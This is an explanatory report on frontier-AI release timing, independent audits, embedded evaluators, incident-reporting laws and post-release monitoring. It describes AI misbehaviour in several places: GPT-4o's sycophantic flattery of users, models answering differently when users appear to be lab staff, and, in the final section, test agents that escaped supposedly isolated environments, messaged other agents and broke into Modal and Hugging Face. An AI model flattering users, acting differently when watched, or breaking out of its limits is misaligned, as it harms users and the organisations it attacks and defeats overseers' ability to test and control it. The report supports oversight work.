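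The decision can depend on who does the calculation. A supplier that received all the benefit and paid for only a tenth of the harm would save €15,000 by delaying release for a fortnight but lose €56,000 in benefit, so it would reject even that delay. This is the argument for letting someone else decide, or for making the supplier pay for more of the harm.

For a frontier model, the sums are far larger and the estimates less reliable. Say a release is worth $100 million a day to its users and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. A 60-day wait costs $6 billion, so waiting is worthwhile if p × d exceeds 0.6%. One expert might estimate p × d at 2% and another at 0.1%, and no practical number of tests could prove either of them wrong. Many people would also refuse to treat an irreversible catastrophe as just a large financial loss, and would wait longer than the formula implies.

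### Learning through gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that waiting teaches developers too little. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science that advances by "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". The company's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), credited experience from such deployment with improving its safety systems. On this view, some flaws appear only in real use, so waiting longer does little to reveal them. If the developer releases models in small steps, each model reveals its flaws while it is still too weak to do great damage, and the developer can correct them before the next step. Holding models back would make the eventual step larger and leave users, regulators and the developer less prepared for it.

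The evaluation gap supports the first part of this argument. Use in hospitals revealed the Epic sepsis model's weaknesses, but only after about three years. People learn from a release only if someone looks for flaws and can act on them.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that first framework, grants that the approach has big advantages but identifies a more basic danger, that progress may jump. If a model is far more capable than its predecessor, experience with the predecessor is a poor guide, and the first failure may be catastrophic. Gradual release also depends on being able to withdraw a product, so it offers little protection when anyone can download the model. The case for learning by release is strong for a discharge tool in a closely watched pilot, but much weaker for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, where even one failure could be catastrophic.

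### The 60 to 90 day wait

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that the industry was moving too fast for this kind of learning. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. The sequel in November outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit and a general pacing of the frontier.

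Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to help build the next one, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The limit would not apply to public release. Amodei fears a loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor until people can no longer follow what is happening. METR had reported that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. In terms of the rule above, the wait has a smaller downside than a delayed release, because customers could still use the new model, although they would get its successors later.

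Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the proposed wait. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That is decent evidence that a wait can be productive. The shortness of the 14-day wait is also a sign of strong commercial pressure, since even the person who proposed the wait has so far imposed less than a quarter of the minimum on his own company.

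Some critics think the full wait would achieve too little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates its effect using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend on a speculative model, but the mechanism is plausible. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

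Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and its benefits are great. The disagreement over a pause depends largely on how long it would take to make advanced AI safe. If a year or two of extra care is enough, a modest national slowdown could work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about this without arguing for it.

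David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, made the opposite complaint. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If assessments and audits cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $50 million spends 20%. Sacks adds that such rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses now use.

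The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to companies that have to comply. Amodei's June proposal covered only models above a compute threshold, and the New York law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Under such limits, most start-ups and custom models would escape the costs. The burden would still be greater for a challenger just past the threshold than for Anthropic, which gains from that difference. Anthropic's interest is a reason to read the draft closely, but it isn't evidence that the risks are imaginary. On the same day, its main rival, OpenAI, called for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. That position is closer to Amodei's than OpenAI's older case for gradual release would suggest.

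Exempting small models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about them, especially those that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. A threshold low enough to cover such models would impose the costs Sacks describes on small firms, while a higher one would let the models' makers decide for themselves when a model is ready.

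## Independent audits and outside evaluators

A company that decides for itself when a model is ready can still let outsiders check its reasons. In the autumn of 2026, evaluators moved into Anthropic's offices, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for similar work, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors by the end of the year. An audit has to do more than a test, although people often call all of this work auditing. A laboratory can test a hospital's discharge-letter tool on 1,000 letters and report the error rate, whatever the hospital does next. An auditor compares what an organisation does with what it should do, reports whether the two match, and expects the organisation to respond.

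### What makes an audit work

An auditor needs stated criteria. An auditor can check whether more than one in 1,000 of a discharge tool's letters reaches the family doctor with a dangerous error, but "safe" alone is too vague to check. Without criteria, a company can dismiss a bad result as one person's opinion, and a friendly auditor can approve almost anything. Cotra considers much of the talk of auditing frontier AI premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

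Auditors also need access to more than a system's output. Someone who sees only the finished discharge letters cannot notice a missing allergy, because the allergy is in the notes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier models had the same access as ordinary users. Documents alone are not enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily", he said.

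Independence matters because an auditor who depends on a client has a reason to overlook faults. Brundage and colleagues warn about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, citing Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds. They draw a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, because Boeing had certified too much of its own work.

Auditors must be able to publish their findings so that the people at risk learn of them. The audited organisation must also have a duty to respond, even if it disagrees. For example, when the US National Transportation Safety Board makes a safety recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal.

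An audit leads to a repair only if all of these steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply:

P(fault fixed) = P(criteria cover it) × P(access reveals it) × P(auditor reports it) × P(finding gets out) × P(company acts)

If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the audit leads to a repair in 59% of cases. If any one step falls to 10% and the others stay at 90%, the figure drops below 7%. A company can therefore give an auditor broad access and still make a repair unlikely by controlling what the auditor publishes. The steps also affect each other, since a company that must publish and fix whatever an auditor finds has a reason to show the auditor less.

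### METR's staff at Anthropic

The closest current arrangement is at Anthropic. In October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the non-profit that had evaluated GPT-5. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

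Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes work that METR began on 12 August, before the announcement. The work took more than eleven weeks, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

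METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. When METR measured Anthropic's progress on the company's own index of benchmarks, it got 1.9, but reasonable changes to the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

Access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report made a visible difference. In the public version, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also said that an overall speedup above two seemed "plausible". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that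 one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it gave readers more confidence than the company had.

The August document also argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public version would have struggled to argue this.

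METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

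That is much better than a silent redaction, because readers know how much is missing. But they cannot check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Heavy redaction is also avoidable. Earlier in 2026, METR had assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that any redactions that mattered to its conclusions are noted in the text.

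Readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on the evaluator's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to withdraw. Embedding evaluators in the companies they assess may further weaken their independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, told Krywko that giving auditors a desk among the staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

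METR's record offers some evidence against capture. In May, before the embedding, METR (2026) published a critical review of Anthropic's previous risk report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, criticised the small sample in a staff survey, and pointed out that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It expected Anthropic to revise the report. Still, the criticism did not prevent a product launch, and nobody knows whether METR would keep its access after a finding that did.

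Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But those supervisors work for a public body that keeps its legal powers over the bank even if the bank dislikes a report, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

### OpenAI's assessors and the fight over redactions

In September, OpenAI set out four areas of work for outside assessors, including whether the evidence in a safety case holds up, whether staff followed the case's conditions and whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and wants each claim to name the risks and conditions it covers. If developers write their claims this way, they will provide some of the criteria that Cotra finds missing.

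In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Delaying publication is normal practice for a security flaw, since disclosing it before it is fixed would help attackers. A delay is harder to justify for a judgement on whether a model is fit for release, because the model may be released before users can read the judgement.

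In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to leave the evaluators free to publish. Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators work.

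The fear is reasonable, but the information a rival would find useful is often needed to judge how dangerous a model is. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases a regulator, and publishing a redacted version. This would help most with findings like METR's, because someone outside the company's management could check the missing evidence.

Even full access does not guarantee that an evaluator sees typical behaviour. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI laboratories. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had identified the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is not visible in newer models.

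### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models with public money, so they do not need developers' fees. Their work is also some of the best evidence that outside testing can improve a product. Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes' pre-release testing found safety problems that developers then dealt with. But the institutes' access to models depends on the companies' cooperation, and the British institute's access now seems to depend on the American government as well.

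On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended this as the policy for every new frontier model. The release of Opus 5.5 was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Much of the account comes from unnamed sources, and neither company had responded to Kelly by publication.

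If the reports are right, the British institute may get the models, but only after they have gone on sale. Its staff would have no chance to find a problem before users did. Testers can do little without a right of access, even if they are skilled and independent.

Governments could do all the auditing themselves. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough experts or keep pace with the technology, and would rather not concentrate so much power in one institution. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing. Some of them are from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that might do this work, so they have an interest in the answer, but their argument about expertise is still plausible.

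### The White House accord

The American government has moved some way towards private auditors, but without the supervision. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising, among other things, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

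The accord is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Its deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors might check. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor of its choice and leaving the criteria for later. The accord's main value may be in bringing companies such as Nvidia and Meta into a practice that Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun.

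| Arrangement | Access | Who pays | Right to publish | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, with internal data and interviews | METR takes no payment but uses Anthropic's models free | Yes, but Anthropic can redact confidential material; METR can disclose that it did | None |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Depends on the scope agreed with each | Unclear | Yes, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | None |
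| British and American institutes | Sometimes early or deeper access, if the company agrees | Taxpayers | Under agreements whose terms the public rarely sees | None of their own |
| Auditors under the White House accord | For each company and its auditor to settle | Presumably the company | Not among the dated commitments | None stated |

The last column matters less than it may seem to, because financial auditors cannot close a company either, yet investors and regulators act on their reports. An AI evaluator's finding has a similar effect only if somebody else has the power and the will to act on it.

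### Levels of assurance

These arrangements differ so much that a buyer learns very little from hearing that an outsider audited a model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can examine | What they can detect | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Some errors in the company's claims about that system | Yes |
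| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | More of the models' internals, full safety cases, computing records, past incidents and staff in several departments | More errors, including some in how the company is run, but probably not fraud | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Every model in full, and any area of concern | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, hardware and governance | Any significant deception | Not yet |

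A company audited at a high level is not necessarily safe, since an auditor could establish with great confidence that its safeguards are poor. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It counts an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later work inside Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 in length and access, but it examined how fast the company's research was accelerating, and AAL-2 calls for a much broader review.

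Breadth matters because auditors can assess one part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might approve a company's public chatbot while staff use a more capable internal model with wider permissions. Or the company might relax a filter the week after the audit, just as Epic could change the prompt behind a hospital's discharge tool. They recommend that each audit list the assumptions its conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For a product that changes every few weeks, this seems more useful than a dated certificate.

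### Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001

Many buyers will encounter outside auditing as a certificate. In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. To meet the standard, an organisation must assess risks and effects on people, give named staff responsibility, audit itself and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation explains in writing which it applies and why it leaves out the rest.

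To get a certificate, the organisation hires a certification body, whose auditors first review the organisation's documents and then check whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance visit each year. If the auditors find a serious failure, the organisation has to correct it to obtain or keep the certificate. Most of the arrangements at AI laboratories impose no comparable duty to respond.

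But the standard sets no maximum error rate, and its auditors do not test whether a product is accurate, fair or secure. The maker of a discharge tool could earn the certificate after deciding that a dangerous error in 1% of drafts is acceptable, recording its reasons and assigning a manager to review them every year. A hospital that wanted at most one such error in 1,000 drafts could not rely on that certificate. The organisation also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and it usually publishes the certificate but not the auditors' report.

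Anthropic announced that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025. The certification is fair evidence that the company has working procedures for managing risk, but it does not show whether a particular Claude model will diagnose a patient correctly. A buyer should ask for the certificate's scope and list of controls, and separately for test results.

### Whether companies act on findings

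The last condition for a sound audit is that someone responds to its findings. In November 2026, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, tried to measure how often this happens. It collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The paper classified 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks.

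Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of them (86%). A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company documented it publicly and credited the finding.

This definition is demanding, and a company could have acted on many of the 154 findings without meeting it. It might have fixed a weakness without announcing it, to avoid attracting attackers, or described the fix without mentioning who found the problem. Its own staff might have found the same fault earlier. It might also have retired the model, or concluded for good reasons that the evaluators were wrong and never said so. Correcting a risk report after criticism, as METR expected Anthropic to do, would probably not count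 either, because the report is not itself a safeguard.

The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how often companies ignore danger. But even if companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 significant ones would remain, or 43% of the total. An evaluator who reports a hazard and hears nothing also cannot tell whether the company fixed it or ignored it. The study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders cannot hold companies to account for their responses, but weaker evidence about how safe the models are.

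Governments did not make up for this. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended similar formal rules for access, response and follow-up. A deadline for a written reply, like the transport secretary's 90 days, would be an easy first step. Companies would have to answer findings but could still reject bad ones.

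### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City has made audits compulsory for software that scores or ranks job applicants. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool before using it.

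For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. If the ratio for women is 0.7, which would look suspect under the four-fifths rule, the employer must publish it, but the city's law does not stop the employer from using the tool. The audit does not have to cover age, disability or whether the tool picks good employees.

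Early compliance appeared very low. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers soon after enforcement began and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision or can overrule a human one. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies, and does not have to tell anyone if it decides it is exempt. The students therefore could not tell which employers were exempt and which were breaking the law, just as the Belfer researchers could not tell an unannounced repair from no repair.

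Those figures are now old, but a later state audit found that the city had done little to check whether companies were complying. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) examined the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in that period. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, staff misdirected 75% of the calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

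Relying on complaints was never likely to work here, because applicants usually learn about a hiring tool from the notice. An employer that illegally withholds the notice therefore also makes complaints less likely. The fines do not make up for this. They start at up to $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a full year could in theory cost about $550,000, but with a 1% chance of being caught, the expected cost is only $5,500. Meanwhile, an employer that does publish a poor ratio may face a discrimination lawsuit.

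New York City required employers to obtain an independent audit and publish the result, but most published nothing that outsiders could find. The weaknesses were in deciding who had to comply and in enforcing the requirement. These weaknesses don't justify abandoning compulsory audits, but a legislature that copies only the requirement to hire an auditor should expect a similar result.

### The audit duty in Illinois

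The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, a year after the law's other duties take effect.

Illinois avoids New York City's worst problem because a missing audit would be obvious. Very few companies train frontier models on this scale, and an official could probably name them all. The year's delay also gives auditors time to recruit and agree on methods. They need that time. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team must match the development team role for role, and the people who could do this work are the ones AI companies most want to hire.

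The criteria could be a bigger difficulty. New York's auditors at least had a formula to apply. If auditors in Illinois mainly check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, the value of the audit will depend largely on how that framework is written. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks are vague about what would stop a release. An auditor can confirm that a company "considered" a pause, as it promised to, without learning whether it should have paused. Illinois will also need officials who can understand the audits and challenge them. New York City's department reviewed 32 companies and missed nearly all the problems that the comptroller's auditors found.

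## Monitoring and incident reporting after release

An audit can be out of date within a week if the supplier changes the system, and the way the system is used can change even if the software doesn't. A hospital with a tool that writes discharge letters may open a new ward and treat kinds of patients the tests left out. Doctors may start pasting old AI-written summaries into their notes, so that the tool repeats its own mistakes. Some errors are also so rare that nobody will see one until the tool has written hundreds of thousands of letters.

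Vadlamani and colleagues list six things to monitor after release, taken from a NIST report: whether the system still does its job, whether the infrastructure around it works, how people use its output, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what wider effects it has. A hospital's IT staff would notice an outage within minutes, but nothing alerts staff when a letter omits an allergy. The hospital may also learn the right answer late or never. It usually knows within days whether a patient had sepsis, but it may never find out that a letter was wrong.

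### The monitoring loop in a hospital

Suppose a discharge letter omits a patient's penicillin allergy, and the family doctor prescribes penicillin. The patient gets a rash but recovers. Preventing a similar case takes seven steps, and no single organisation can do them all.

| Step | Who could do it | Where information gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Epic's software could store the notes, the draft, the final letter, and the versions of the model and prompt | Without the version numbers, nobody can tell whether an update caused the error |
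| Detect | The family doctor, the patient, or hospital staff who check letters | The family doctor may not know that AI drafted the letter, or whom to tell |
| Triage (decide how serious it is) | The hospital's clinical safety staff | A single omission looks like one doctor's slip |
| Contain or withdraw | The hospital can correct the letter and switch the tool off; Epic can restore an earlier version | Other hospitals keep using the tool until someone warns them |
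| Investigate | The hospital has the notes, Epic the full prompt and OpenAI the model | Privacy rules and trade secrets keep the three apart |
| Report | The hospital can tell Epic and a regulator; Epic can tell OpenAI and its other customers | The law may not require anyone to report |
| Correct | Epic can change the prompt, OpenAI the model and the hospital its checks | The hospital cannot retest a change it has not heard about |

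Detection is probably the weakest step. Suppose the hospital accepts one dangerous letter in 1,000, and an update raises the rate to one in 100. Staff who check 100 random letters a month would find no dangerous letters in about 37% of months. If the tool had not changed, they would still find at least one in about 10% of months, so a single error is not enough to show that the tool has got worse.

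Pooling the checks solves much of this problem. Fifty hospitals that each check 100 letters a month would together expect to find five dangerous ones a month before the update and 50 after it. Epic could easily collect the results because its customers already use its software, but a national health service would have less reason to downplay them.

Groningen kept outside companies from reviewing its patients' data, so Epic's engineers would have to look for the fault without seeing the case. The hospital could send them the version numbers and an invented patient record that produces the same omission. Preparing this takes effort, so a busy hospital may just correct the letter.

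Vadlamani and colleagues add that companies have to correct a deployed system quickly, which usually rules out retraining the whole model. The realistic options are to change its instructions or go back to an earlier version, and OpenAI did both in April 2025.

### Staged release and the GPT-4o rollback

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and monitors the results before giving it to more. A rollback returns everyone to the old version. Both limit the number of people a fault can reach, but a small stage reveals mainly common faults. If a national health service tried a new tool on 1% of its 20,000 daily summaries, an error that occurs once in 1,000 summaries would have an 18% chance of appearing on the first day and a 75% chance of appearing within a week, and someone would still have to notice it.

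On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI checked the update before release. The company ran automated tests of skills and behaviour, had experts talk to the model, ran safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and gave the update to a small group of users to compare it with the old version (an A/B test). The automated tests looked good and the users liked the update. Some of the experts thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions,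 a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped detect the sycophancy, because people tend to like agreeable answers and a sycophantic model can therefore score higher on measures of user approval. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

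OpenAI rolled the model back quickly. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But this fault showed up in ordinary conversations with a huge number of users, so the quick response is little evidence of how soon OpenAI would catch a fault that affects one medical question in 100,000.

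OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let volunteers try some updates earlier, and to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It also said it would block a launch because of experts' impressions, even when the metrics look good. This last change is the most useful, because the experts were right in this case, but the company still decides how much weight to give their doubts.

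OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It now promises to explain even small changes. The update was to ChatGPT, so it probably did not affect the discharge tool that Groningen was testing the same month. But a hospital whose supplier made a similar unannounced change would have no reason to retest the tool.

### Legal duties to report

OpenAI explained its mistake voluntarily. The EU, California and New York have each made some reports compulsory.

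| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious harm to property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
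| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, which under the code of practice include serious cyber security breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
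| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems will have little effect until the postponed rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. After that, if software that ranks emergency calls delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the provider will have to report it. A deployer that discovers a serious incident will have to tell the provider and the authorities.

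The discharge letter that left out the allergy falls outside all three laws, and probably would even if the patient had died. The AI Act mostly leaves injuries from medical devices to the reporting rules for those devices, but the discharge tool is probably neither a medical device nor a high-risk system. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The American laws also impose duties on developers of frontier models, not on hospitals or most software firms.

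Near misses are another gap in incident reporting. If a doctor spots the missing allergy before signing the letter, nobody is hurt and nobody has to report anything, although the tool made the same error as it would in a case that harmed a patient. The flattering version of GPT-4o would probably not have triggered a report either, unless someone had linked it to serious harm.

These thresholds keep regulators from receiving too many trivial reports, but they are too high for a state that wants to learn about problems before a disaster. *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident reports as one of the design choices California has not settled, and concludes that the state still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

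### Models that reached real systems during tests

In 2026, AI models attacked real organisations while developers and governments were testing the models' ability to hack. In such a test, a model typically has to find a secret hidden on a simulated network. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards that released models have, to measure the most the models could do.

| Tester | What it had assumed | How it found out | From first known attack to discovery | From discovery to publication |
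|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The test environment was sealed off | A security alert; one victim had already noticed | 10 days | 2 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | The models had no internet access | A search of old records after OpenAI's disclosure | Over 3 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | The same | Gathering records for METR | About 7 months | Several weeks at most |
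| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Models with internet access would not target real people | General security monitoring | 3 days | 7 days |

OpenAI had warnings well before its models attacked anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet and leave messages for other agents, although the tests allowed neither. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, security staff opened an incident, repaired the service and allowed testing to resume. The people leading that response did not know about the messages seen in May. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) had described the test environment as "highly isolated".

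On 9 July, an agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud platform. Two days later, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. The company linked the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI had detected the problem in May but failed at the triage stage of the monitoring loop.

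Three days after the disclosure, Forlini (2026) reported growing pressure on OpenAI to explain what had happened, in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. On 26 August, OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

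OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it. The 30-minute rule seems especially valuable because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

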